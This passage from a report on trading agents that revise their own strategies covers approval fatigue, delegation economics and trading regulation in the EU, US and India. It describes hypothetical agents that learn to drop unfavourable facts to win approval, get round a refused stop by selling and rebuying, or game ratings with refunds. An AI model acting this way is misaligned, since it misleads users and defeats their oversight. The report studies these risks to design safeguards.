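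Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than acting if the user judges perfectly and asking has no downside of its own. They also show that the advantage of asking shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. After a good month, an agent might put the chance of a gain at 90% when the true chance may still be 60%. By the agent's own calculation, acting is then worth $230, and asking is better only if the user is right more than 87% of the time. The rules for which changes need approval should therefore be set in code, so that an overconfident agent cannot skip the question.

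A user who approves everything adds nothing. The change is still worth $20, and after the $50 cost of asking, the user is $30 worse off than with no change at all. Yet this user is "right" 60% of the time, because 60% of the changes are good, and putting q = 0.6 into the formula gives a misleading $44. The formula assumes that the user is equally good at recognising good and bad changes. A more general version separates the two:

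value of asking = 180g − 160b

Here g is the share of good changes the user approves, and b is the share of bad changes the user approves. If the user's answers don't depend on the quality of the change, g equals b, and asking is worth $20 × g, which is never more than acting without asking is worth.

*The Off-Switch Game* uses a fairly optimistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of error and describes the original assumptions as typically unrealistic. They also look doubtful for trading, where a change to one number can double a possible loss without looking any more important on screen.

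### When the approver knows too little

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. An informed boss picks the best option. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because picking something else blindly could be worse. The boss's expected payoff is

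EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of becoming informed

where B is the value of the boss's preferred option and α is the fraction of B that the boss gets, on average, from the subordinate's preferred option.

Suppose a user has the formal right to refuse any proposal but studies only one decision in ten, and the agent proposes a change 90% of the time. The user then makes 10% of the decisions, the agent makes 81%, and nothing changes in the remaining 9%.

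This inattention can be sensible. A fully informed user gains (1 − eα)B more than an uninformed one. If B is $300 and both e and α are 0.9, the difference is $57, which may not be worth an hour of reading. The gain from checking falls as the agent's proposals get better, so the user has a reason to stop checking an agent with a good record and may not notice when its proposals get worse. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgent decisions also shift real authority to the subordinate.

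*Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)*, a set of notes on the economics of informal authority, models a boss who must approve or veto the next project knowing only what past ones paid. A user who looks only at the account balance is in a similar position and may start to chase recent performance. By the formula above, this user would contribute little. If the revision is worth two percentage points a year, as in the earlier calculation, a user who approves whichever version did better over a month would have a q of 0.53. Asking would then be worth $20.20, or 20 cents more than acting. After a year of results, q rises to 0.62 and the advantage to about $31, which still doesn't cover a $50 cost.

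The same user may judge other questions very well. A user who needs the money for a house next year knows better than any agent whether they can afford to lose $2,000. Asking for approval is therefore most useful for questions about the user's goals and tolerance for loss, and least useful for market forecasts.

Aghion and Tirole also describe how an uninformed boss can keep some control when one of the options would clearly do harm. The boss can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules that option out. The user of a trading agent could likewise refuse any revision that lacks a planned loss, calculated by code and compared with the mandate. The user could enforce this without having an opinion on the stock.

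One argument for giving up formal authority is that employees put less effort into finding good ideas when they expect the boss to overrule them. This applies less well to trading agents, because software doesn't become discouraged. The reasons for letting an agent change its strategy without asking are mostly speed and the user's limited attention.

### How attention wears out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The best measurements come from coding agents and everyday assistants, not trading agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

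In an experiment in the same article, 1,053 paid testers each worked with the agent until the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A language model acting as an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%.

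If trading users caught bad changes as often as these testers did and approved every good change, asking about the revision above would add $160 times the share of bad changes caught. That is about $22 at the testers' average rate, $27 at their rate early in a session and $8 at their rate after 50 prompts, all less than a $50 cost.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with its own reviewer, and the testers' own work was not at risk. People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The published counts imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the actions that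 overreached, slightly more than an automated reviewer did. These participants saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, while the coding testers had to recognise a dangerous command during other work.

The content of a request therefore seems to matter as well as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to change "170" to "150" has the same fault if it doesn't show the planned loss.

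Many users eventually switch approval prompts off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. This could be due to fatigue or justified trust, and the figures don't show which. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative commercial agents offer is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

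Asking users to approve strategy changes may remain more effective than asking them to approve trades. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans its agent presents. A strategy change resembles a plan because it covers many later actions and gives the user something substantial to read. AllPath's user refused two of six nightly proposals. But this advantage depends on keeping proposals rare. STEWARD makes at most 12 prompt changes a year, while AllPath made about six revisions a week to its paper account when it ran without approval. At that pace, a user would receive 50 requests in about two months. Because the requests would be spread over many evenings, the user's attention might not fall as quickly as it did in the coding sessions.

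### When the agent learns from approvals

An agent that remembers which proposals its user accepted can learn to write more persuasive ones, even if it has no intention to deceive. Suppose the agent could say that the lower stop "raises the planned loss from $1,200 to $2,000" or that it "gives the position room to recover, as it did three times last month". If the user approves the second wording more often and the agent saves whatever worked, its later proposals will mention room to recover and leave out the $2,000.

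A rising approval rate is a poor measure of success. In an invented example, the user at first approves 70% of good changes and 30% of bad ones. After the agent's wording improves, the user approves 90% of good changes and 60% of bad ones.

| | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Overall approval rate | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 30% | 54% | $78 |
| After | 90% | 60% | 78% | $66 |

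The agent's approval rate rises by almost half while the user loses $12 per proposal. A developer who tracked only approvals would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned what its user wanted.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who benefits from getting proposals through will withhold information that would help the boss judge them, unless the two mostly want the same thing. An agent that learns from approvals has a similar incentive to leave out whatever leads to refusals. There is no direct evidence of this from trading agents. The closest case is the simulated customer-service agent described earlier, which began to grant unreasonable refunds because they earned good ratings.

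Approvals can also mislead an honest agent about its user's preferences. Suppose the agent thinks a change has a 60% chance of being good. An approval should raise that estimate to 86% (0.48 ÷ 0.56) if the user judges correctly 80% of the time, but leave it at 60% if the user approves everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust. An agent that stopped asking after ten approvals in a row could be mistaking the user's fatigue for satisfaction.

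Refusals are also difficult to learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* explains that agents often look for another route when a user denies permission, which is useful if the user objected only to the method. But if a user refuses to lower the stop to $150, the agent could sell at $170 as required, buy the shares back a minute later and set a new stop at $150. This would obey the refusal but still expose the user to the larger loss. Recording the reason for a refusal helps, as does limiting the total loss, however it occurs.

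Developers can reduce the agent's incentive to persuade its user. They can have code write the factual part of every request, so that the agent supplies only its argument. They can also keep approvals out of the score the agent tries to improve, and grade its proposals on whether they stay within the mandate and perform in replay as the agent said they would. The agent still needs to remember what its user refused, or it will keep asking for the same thing.

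### Small steps that add up

A series of approved changes can take a strategy somewhere the user would never have agreed to go in one step. Suppose an agent sets a stop 5% below the purchase price and later widens that distance by a tenth, ten times over:

5% × 1.1¹⁰ = 13.0%

On an $8,000 position, the planned loss rises from $400 to about $1,040. The first change adds only $40 and the last adds about $94. A user who compares each new version with the current one sees the stop move by a tenth each time.

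A code gate can fail in the same way. If its rule is "no stop more than 10% wider than the current one", it accepts all ten changes. If the rule is instead "no stop more than 20% wider than the one in the mandate", the limit is 6%, so the gate accepts the first change, to 5.5%, and blocks the second, to 6.05%.

Medical regulators face the same problem with software that learns. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that makers of such software describe in advance the changes they expected to make and the tests for accepting them. If the agency approved this plan, the maker could release updates that followed it without asking again. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated which changes different tests would accept in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

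The simulated software diagnosed a disease. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five percentage points on either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and improved at least one of them. In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep.

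When the test compared each update only with the latest approved version, about nine updates passed, and both measures fell from roughly 79% to 72%. When each update had to pass a comparison with every earlier approved version, only about one did, and both measures stayed near 78%.

Comparing updates only with the original worked equally well here but did worse in another simulation. There, the proposed updates first got much better than the original, which scored 70%, and then repeatedly got worse and better again. Because the original was so easy to match, this test accepted about 42 updates and finished at 75%, while the tests that used later versions finished at about 80%.

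Trading agents need both kinds of comparison, for different purposes. Loss limits should always refer to the original mandate, because the mandate records what the user agreed to, and a series of small changes is not a new agreement. A user who wants to accept more risk can change the mandate. Quality checks should also refer to the best earlier version. For example, if an agent has learned to attach a stop to every purchase, a revision that does so for only 90% of purchases shouldn't pass just because the first version did so for only 80%.

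The statistical tests would transfer poorly to trading agents. Each round of the simulations supplied new patients with known diagnoses, often 200 or more, while a trading agent needs years to learn whether a change improved its returns. The tests also failed when the ranking of versions kept changing, as it can in markets. In that simulation, software updated under the strict test averaged 69% on both measures, compared with 71% for software left unchanged. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to automatic tests.

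Creep can also spread across several settings. If an agent makes a position 10% larger and its stop 10% wider, the planned loss rises by 21%. The limit should therefore apply to the planned loss in dollars as well as to each setting. It is unclear how common one-way creep is in practice. AllPath's automatic revisions moved stops in both directions.

### Ranges set in advance

A pre-authorised range lets the agent change its strategy without asking, within limits the user has chosen. Aghion and Tirole's analysis suggests delegating a decision if it matters little to the user or if the agent's interests in it closely match the user's. They give the example of shareholders, who vote on fundamental changes such as mergers and leave most other decisions to the directors.

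Economists study how wide such a range should be under the name "optimal delegation". Suppose the best distance for a stop depends on market conditions and is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The agent can read those conditions and the user cannot, but the agent always sets the stop two points too wide. When 8% would be best, it chooses 10%. A simple way to score each arrangement is the average squared distance from the best stop, in points, where lower is better:

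- If the user fixes the stop at 10%, the score is 8.3.
- If the agent chooses freely, the score is 4.0.
- If the agent chooses freely up to a cap of 13%, the score is 2.9.

The 13% cap is the best one in this example, and it equals the top of the range minus the agent's bias (15 − 2). It prevents the agent from setting the widest stops and otherwise leaves it free to use what it knows. If the bias grows to five points, the best cap falls to 10%. The agent then always chooses 10%, so the user might as well set a fixed stop of 10%. An agent should have less freedom the more its choices differ from the user's.

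Nobody knows an agent's bias this precisely, but the example shows where a limit helps most. If the agent tends to set stops too wide, the user needs a maximum distance more than a minimum. Aghion and Tirole add that the contract should rule out an option if both sides know in advance that it is harmful, and that the boss should keep a right of veto if they can learn this only later. A user who never wants to trade with borrowed money can forbid it on the first day, but might not realise until later that the agent has put half the account into companies with the same main customer.

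A range lets changes take effect immediately, and the user has to decide only once. Like any coded limit, though, it allows poor choices within the range and misses anything nobody has expressed in numbers.

Users may also be reluctant to commit themselves in advance. One group in Yan's experiment set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group's block rate for unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action separately. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, 133 had the user's approval. The group did not reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was counted. The conditions differed in several ways, so the study can't show which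 feature caused the weaker protection. Asking users for a dollar limit might produce firmer commitments than letting them put off the decision by choosing "ask", but that is untested.

A trading range has to stay fixed while the agent learns. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" buttons reduce user fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. It also cites Anthropic's figure that confining its coding agent to a restricted environment cut permission prompts by 84%. Like a trading range, this method is only as good as the restrictions it sets.

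### Notice, veto and delay

Under notice with a right of veto, the agent announces a change, which takes effect unless the user objects. This suits users who often don't respond, but it counts their silence as consent. Suppose a user reads 30% of notices and judges the changes correctly 80% of the time. For the revision at the start of this section, each change the user reads is worth $112 (340 × 0.8 − 160).

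- With a veto, unread changes take effect: 0.3 × 112 + 0.7 × 20 = $47.60.
- With required approval, unread changes do not: 0.3 × 112 = $33.60.

The veto is better by $14 because an unread change gains $20 on average. If unread changes lost $20 on average, requiring approval would be better by $14. A change should therefore take effect without a reply only when changes of that kind are likely to be good for the user. A change that brings the account back within its mandate usually qualifies. A change that raises the planned loss needs the user's agreement, even if the agent expects it to be profitable.

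A delay gives the user time to object. AllPath's user typically answered within nine hours but once took more than 80, so a 24-hour window would have closed before the slowest answer arrived. Even if nobody reads the notice, code can replay past decisions with the change applied during the delay. The developer could also make the agent propose the change again a week later and drop it if the original reason no longer applies. This would filter out some reactions to a single bad day.

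The old strategy keeps trading during the delay, so if the change repairs a broken position cap, a day's wait leaves the account without a working limit. A delay also doesn't prevent gradual creep, since ten small changes can each take effect after a day's wait.

### Paper trials and later reversal

In a paper trial, the new version trades simulated money while the old one keeps the real account. A trial can quickly reveal a misread unit, an unexpected jump in turnover or a stop order that never reaches the market. The user also doesn't have to do anything until there are results to review. But a trial can't show within a month which version earns more, and a user who decides by the result again has a q of about 0.53.

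A trial can also miss the situation the change is meant to handle. If the stock falls below $170 about three times a year, a one-month trial has only a 22% chance of including such a fall. Without one, the old and new stops would produce identical trades. Replaying past falls is a better test of this change. Paper accounts can also make a strategy look better than it is, as the DX laboratory's did.

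With later review, the change takes effect at once and the user can undo it afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation". The boss can take back a decision at a cost, and so does it only when the harm exceeds that cost. This saves attention for serious mistakes but lets minor ones through. If examining and reversing a change costs the user $50, the user has no reason to reverse one that does $40 of damage, but ten such changes do $400 of damage. Periodically comparing the whole strategy with the original mandate would reveal the total.

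The timing of the review matters because reversing a rule doesn't reverse its trades. The user can move the stop from $150 back to $170 while the price is above $170. If the price has already fallen to $155, the user can still sell, but 40 shares that should have brought in about $6,800 now bring in $6,200. AllPath's user typically took eight days to remove unwanted rules, which would be harmless if a rule hadn't fired but expensive if it had. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show how easily the user could recover from an action. For a trading revision, the prompt would show which orders the revision could trigger before the next review.

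| Arrangement | When a change takes effect | Work for the user | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every change | When the user agrees | A decision each time | Bad changes that a tired or uninformed user approves |
| Pre-authorised range | At once, within the range | Setting the limits and reviewing them | Poor choices within the limits and anything not expressed in numbers |
| Notice with a veto | At once, or after a set period | Reading notices | Bad changes in notices the user ignores |
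| Delayed effect | After a fixed wait | None unless the user wants to look | Faults that nobody looks for and gradual creep |
| Paper trial | After the trial | Reading the results | Rare events, real trading costs and small differences in returns |
| Later review with reversal | At once | Regular reviews | Losses before the review and changes too small to be worth reversing |

These arrangements work better together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. For a trading agent, the gate could forbid borrowing and allow changes that keep the planned loss within the mandate. If an allowed change increased the planned loss, it would take effect after a notice and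 a short delay. A change that exceeds the mandate would wait until the user approved it.

If the mandate limits the planned loss to $1,200, the agent would have to ask the user before moving the stop from $170 to $150, because that raises the planned loss to $2,000. It could move the stop from $170 to $180 without asking, since that lowers the planned loss to $800. The tighter stop could still cost the user money by selling in every brief dip, and a loss limit would not catch that. The user would have to notice it in a later review or set a separate limit on how often the agent may trade.

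## What the law requires when a trading strategy changes

An agent has to ask before raising the planned loss above $1,200 only if somebody built it that way. The law partly requires this of professional money managers, through two separate duties. Firms that trade by algorithm must test and authorise a changed algorithm before using it, which mainly protects the market and the firm. Funds and advisers must tell or ask their clients about certain changes, which protects the clients. A firm can fulfil the first duty without its clients learning of the change. People who run their own agents usually get neither protection.

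### Knight Capital's faulty update

The US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it installed an update incorrectly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the error in an October 2013 order.

Knight was updating the program that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked. When the market opened, orders carrying the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg should have stopped once a customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending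 orders.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The account that held these positions had a limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it.

Staff made the fault worse by trying to undo the change. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if it still works with the parts of the system that have changed since. A trading agent could fail in the same way if it restored an old strategy file that gives position limits as percentages, when the program now reads them as fractions.

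People wrote Knight's update, so the case is evidence about releasing changes, not about software revising itself. The losses would also be much smaller in a retail account, where an agent can usually reach only one customer's money. But AllPath's agent released 56 revisions in five weeks, and each release could have gone wrong.

### Testing and sign-off in the EU

Investment firms that trade by algorithm in the EU have to follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, treated it as current law in a briefing for national regulators in February. A new or substantially updated algorithm goes through these steps:

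1. The firm tests whether the algorithm behaves in unintended ways, follows the trading venues' rules and keeps working when markets are under stress.
2. It tests the algorithm's behaviour in an environment separate from live trading.
3. A person chosen by senior management authorises the release.
4. The firm sets limits on the number of instruments and venues, on the price, value and number of orders, and on the positions the strategy may hold.
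5. It records the date and nature of any material change, who made it and who approved it.

Once a year, the firm's risk staff review all its algorithms and strategies and write a report, which senior management has to approve. The firm also tests whether its systems could handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

The firm must also have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This offers less protection than the name suggests, because it leaves existing positions open. A stop-loss order waiting at an exchange is also unexecuted, so if the stop in the opening example were such an order, cancelling everything would leave the 40 shares without a stop.

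A firm must still follow these rules, and test a changed strategy, when a trader confirms each order. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a program decides any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person then authorises it. The regulation exempts an algorithm from testing only if it picks investments and people place the orders by hand.

The regulation does not define a "substantial update" or a "material change". In its briefing, ESMA defines both as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, changed risk thresholds, a replaced supplier or data feed, and retrained machine-learning components. By this definition, moving a stop from $170 to $150, refitting parameters or switching to another vendor's language model would each be a material change. ESMA describes the briefing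 as non-binding, so a firm could argue for a narrower definition.

ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, which is the same problem as the creep in the simulated medical software. ESMA tells firms to manage this problem but doesn't say how.

The regulation is poorly suited to an agent that changes its strategy every day. If each of AllPath's 56 revisions counted as a substantial update, a firm running it would have needed a designated person to authorise every one. A currency system that updates its weights 480 times a day could not comply if each update counted. The requirement to record who made a change is also written for changes made by people.

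A firm could solve this by letting the agent learn in a test environment and releasing a new version once a month. It could instead ask its designated person to authorise the learning method and a range of permitted results, and argue that changes within that range are not substantial. The regulation doesn't mention the second approach, and ESMA's broad definition of a substantial change leaves little room for it, so monthly releases look legally safer.

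Firms remain responsible for algorithms they buy from others. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that firms may not realise they are using an algorithm when it is embedded in a supplier's system.

If one party's algorithm generates an order and another party executes it, ESMA considers the executing party to be trading by algorithm. If only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible for compliance. Taken literally, this would make an EU retail broker responsible for testing the agents its customers connect. But ESMA's examples concern professional arrangements, such as one firm generating orders for another, so it may not have had private customers in mind.

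### Order limits in the US and registration in India

The US market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or give customers access to one. They must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes, and must review these controls every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty.

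The rule applies to orders, so a broker has nothing extra to do however often a strategy changes. This makes the rule easy to apply to learning agents, and it would have helped contain a runaway program like Knight's. But it cannot help a user whose agent fails to sell at $170, because there is no order to block.

FINRA's 2015 Regulatory Notice 15-09 comes closer to the EU's approach. It recommends that brokers test changed algorithms before release, track code changes, introduce new strategies on a small scale and be able to switch them off. The notice is guidance to firms, and it doesn't require anyone to consult a customer.

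FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying a firm's algorithmic share-trading strategies to register and pass an exam. If a broker's agent modified its own strategy, FINRA would have to decide whom the requirement covers. It would most obviously apply to the employee who supervises the agent, though that person may never have seen the modification.

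India regulates changes to retail algorithms more directly. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued a framework in February 2025 and phased it in until April 2026. Brokers need an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer and approval for later changes. Every order carries an identifier for the algorithm that generated it, so the exchange can stop one algorithm without stopping the rest.

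SEBI treats an algorithm as a "black box" if users cannot see and reproduce its logic. The provider of a black-box algorithm must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. An agent that rewrote its rules every night could therefore need a new registration every day, which would make the agent practically impossible to offer.

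Under SEBI's framework, customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send orders faster than a set rate, initially ten per second. An agent that trades a few times a day is far below this rate. The framework is therefore stricter about strategies that companies sell than about those that people build for themselves, even if both change equally often. It also requires approval for a change from an exchange, not from the customer whose money is at risk.

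### Changes that funds and advisers cannot make alone

Section 13 of the Investment Company Act of 1940 requires US investment funds to get their shareholders' consent for a short list of changes, including departures from their stated policies on borrowing, lending and concentrating investments in one industry. A fund can add to the list by declaring other policies "fundamental", which means that only a shareholder vote can change them.

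The shareholder vote passes with either more than half of all shares or 67% of the shares represented at a meeting where more than half are represented. Holders of about a third of the shares can therefore approve a change for everyone (0.5 × 0.67 = 33.5%). A fund needs a rule like this because it cannot run a different strategy for each shareholder, whereas a trading agent usually has one user, who can approve or reject the change.

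The manager decides everything outside the fundamental policies and could replace every share in the portfolio without a shareholder vote. Shareholders keep control of a few decisions that would change the kind of risk they are taking.

The SEC's fund-name rule adds a duty to give notice. If a fund's name suggests a focus, such as small companies, the fund must normally keep at least 80% of its assets in investments that match that focus. Unless this policy is fundamental, the fund can change it after giving shareholders at least 60 days' notice. Shareholders cannot block the change, but they can sell before it takes effect. In 2023 the SEC widened the range of names the rule covers but kept the notice period.

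The 60-day wait applies only to changes that would make a fund's name misleading, which funds seldom make. A user could tolerate a similar wait before an agent switched from large US companies to cryptocurrencies. But sixty days would be far too long for most changes to a trading agent. At its September pace, AllPath's paper account could have gone through about 50 revisions in that time.

Investment advisers have more flexibility. An adviser with discretion can trade without asking the client, while other advisers need the client's agreement to each trade. Either way, US law requires the adviser to act in the client's best interest, which depends on the client's goals and circumstances. An adviser with discretion may lower a stop if the larger possible loss still suits the client. If the client has set a maximum loss of $1,200, the adviser has to ask before exceeding it.

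In 2017, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers, which are advisers that manage portfolios mostly by software. The staff suggested that these firms adopt procedures for testing their code and for telling clients about code changes that may materially affect their portfolios. These procedures are suggested rather than required, and they don't include getting clients' consent to the changes.

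The rules would therefore lead to very different results if the stop in the opening example moved from $170 to $150:

| Who runs the strategy | What the firm would have to do | What the client could expect |
|---|---|---|
| EU investment firm | Test, authorise and record the change, if it counts as material | Nothing under the algorithm rules |
| US broker, for orders it sends to an exchange | Keep blocking orders that break its limits | Nothing under the market-access rule |
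| Provider of a black-box algorithm in India | Register the changed algorithm again | Nothing directly |
| US fund | Follow its own policies | A vote only if the stop is a fundamental policy |
| US adviser with discretion | Check that the larger loss suits the client | A request only if the change exceeds the mandate |
| User's own agent | Nothing | Whatever the software happens to show |

### Who answers for a person's own agent

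Brokers' agreements make the customer responsible for a connected agent. Under Robinhood's public terms, customers accept all the risk of orders their agents place, as InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reported at the launch. Lawyers at the US firm Husch Blackwell note on LexBlog that Robinhood treats the agent's investment decisions as the user's own. They think the wording suggests the user would also be responsible if the agent broke the law.

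The terms for employees who test Robinhood's own agent are more detailed, though the public version may differ. They make the tester responsible for the strategy and all resulting trades, and describe the agent as carrying out strategies that the tester has configured and authorised. Yet Robinhood can change the available models, tools and safety controls without notice during the test. It promises to tell testers if it switches to another company's language model, but not if the same company supplies a new version. A tester could therefore be responsible for losses caused by a change that Robinhood made without telling them.

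These terms also make the tester responsible for manipulative trading by the agent, whether or not the tester intended it. Robinhood excludes its liability for investment losses as far as the law permits, and the main remedy it offers a dissatisfied tester is to stop using the agent.

However, a contract cannot determine who is responsible under securities law. In the US, any term in which a customer waives a firm's compliance with the Securities Exchange Act is void. If a court or the SEC decided that a broker's own agent was making recommendations, the broker would have a duty to act in the customer's best interest, regardless of how the agreement described the agent's output.

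The Husch Blackwell lawyers first ask whether an autonomous agent gives investment advice in the legal sense. If it does, someone has to count as the adviser. That could be the company that developed the agent, the platform that runs it or a firm that licenses it to users, and the SEC might decide case by case. Intent is also a problem, because US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. If an agent learned to do this because it was profitable, without anyone planning it, prosecutors would have trouble showing whose intent that was. They would have the same difficulty with learned collusion.

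In Sweden, the difference between a licensed service and a customer's own agent is clearer. The Swedish business newspaper Realtid reports that there is no supervisory responsibility for private individuals' own agents. This is the newspaper's wording, not a quotation from Finansinspektionen, the financial regulator. In March 2025, the regulator joined ESMA in warning people about taking investment advice from AI, pointing out that public AI tools are unsupervised and have no duty to act in a customer's best interest.

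Realtid contrasts this with Avanza Sigma, a service the Swedish broker Avanza presented in August 2026. An algorithm picks individual shares according to a strategy the customer has chosen. Because Avanza is a licensed firm, it has to assess whether the service suits the customer, handle complaints and answer for how it manages the money. The service requires at least 1 million kronor and costs 0.55% to 0.85% a year. Customers with less money can use licensed robo-advisers that buy funds, but building an unsupervised agent may be much cheaper for someone who wants an algorithm to pick individual shares.

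### What lawmakers asked the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about trading agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked whether a broker keeps all its usual obligations when a customer connects someone else's agent. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, whether developers should have a duty to act in users' best interest, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws.

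The letter mentions trade approval and transaction logs as possible safeguards, but none of the 13 questions covers what should happen when an agent changes its strategy after the user has authorised it. If the SEC answered all of them, a user might learn who was liable for a bad trade but not whether anyone should have told them about the strategy change that led to it.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. They had not received a reply when Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) appeared on 27 July, and no later public answer is known. They also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. That proposal concerned technology that puts a firm's interests ahead of its customers', so reviving it would not by itself give users a say in strategy changes.

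Atkins had already said at a Senate hearing in February that he shared a senator's concerns about autonomous agents but that "people are still experimenting" with them, according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*. In the spring, Atkins (2026) argued in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that software does not always fit the law's separate categories of broker, exchange and clearing agency. His example was a blockchain program that executes trades, manages collateral and runs strategies in a single system.

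FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* reports that in the same speech he rejected an entirely new set of rules for AI but promised to hold firms accountable for the outcomes of the AI tools they deploy. That would clearly cover a broker's own agent, but it is less clear that a broker "deploys" an agent that a customer built and connected.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

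The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, has rules for systems that continue to learn after release, but only for those classed as "high-risk". Providers of these systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A substantial modification requires a new compliance assessment, but a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned for it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documents.

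Under this exception, a provider can have the limits of a system's learning assessed once, in advance, and then let the system learn within them. This solves the problem that the algorithmic trading regulation leaves open. For a trading agent, the documents might specify that the stop price may move only between $170 and $190.

Trading agents do not currently have to follow these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses in finance covers judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. The law firm Linklaters confirms this in its summary of the ESMA briefing. The EU reviews the list every year, so it could add trading.

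An agent that deals directly with people may still fall under the Act's transparency rules, which require the provider to make clear to them that they are dealing with an AI system. A user of a trading agent already knows this, and the rules don't require the provider to tell the user that the agent's strategy has changed.

### Whether agent providers should have to ask

The case for extending client-consent duties is that a company charging for software that decides what a customer buys and when to sell is doing much of an adviser's work, and the customer needs the same protection. An adviser would have to ask the client before exceeding an agreed $1,200 loss, and it's hard to see why a company should be exempt because the change came from its software.

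Providers know things users cannot find out, such as whether they have changed a model without changing its name. A market that relies on users to compare providers and leave the careless ones cannot work well if users don't know when a strategy has changed.

Asking the user to approve a strategy change is sometimes practical. Finder reports that the broker Public requires approval before one of its agents goes live. A provider that shows the user the initial strategy could also show them a revised strategy if it would exceed the limits they accepted.

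There are good arguments against a duty to ask users about every revision, but they don't apply to a duty limited to changes that exceed the mandate. Asking about every revision would be stricter than the law for human advisers, who can change their methods freely within a client's mandate. It would also produce a stream of requests that users would probably approve without reading. And a 60-day notice period would delay urgent repairs, such as a correction to a broken position cap.

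Identifying the provider is harder. If Colin Edsman's team of Claude agents had a stop at $170, Anthropic might not know about it, and Robinhood would see only the orders. A duty to ask about changes of strategy would be pointless for a company that doesn't have the strategy. It might also lead companies to forbid trading altogether, or push customers towards providers outside the regulator's reach.

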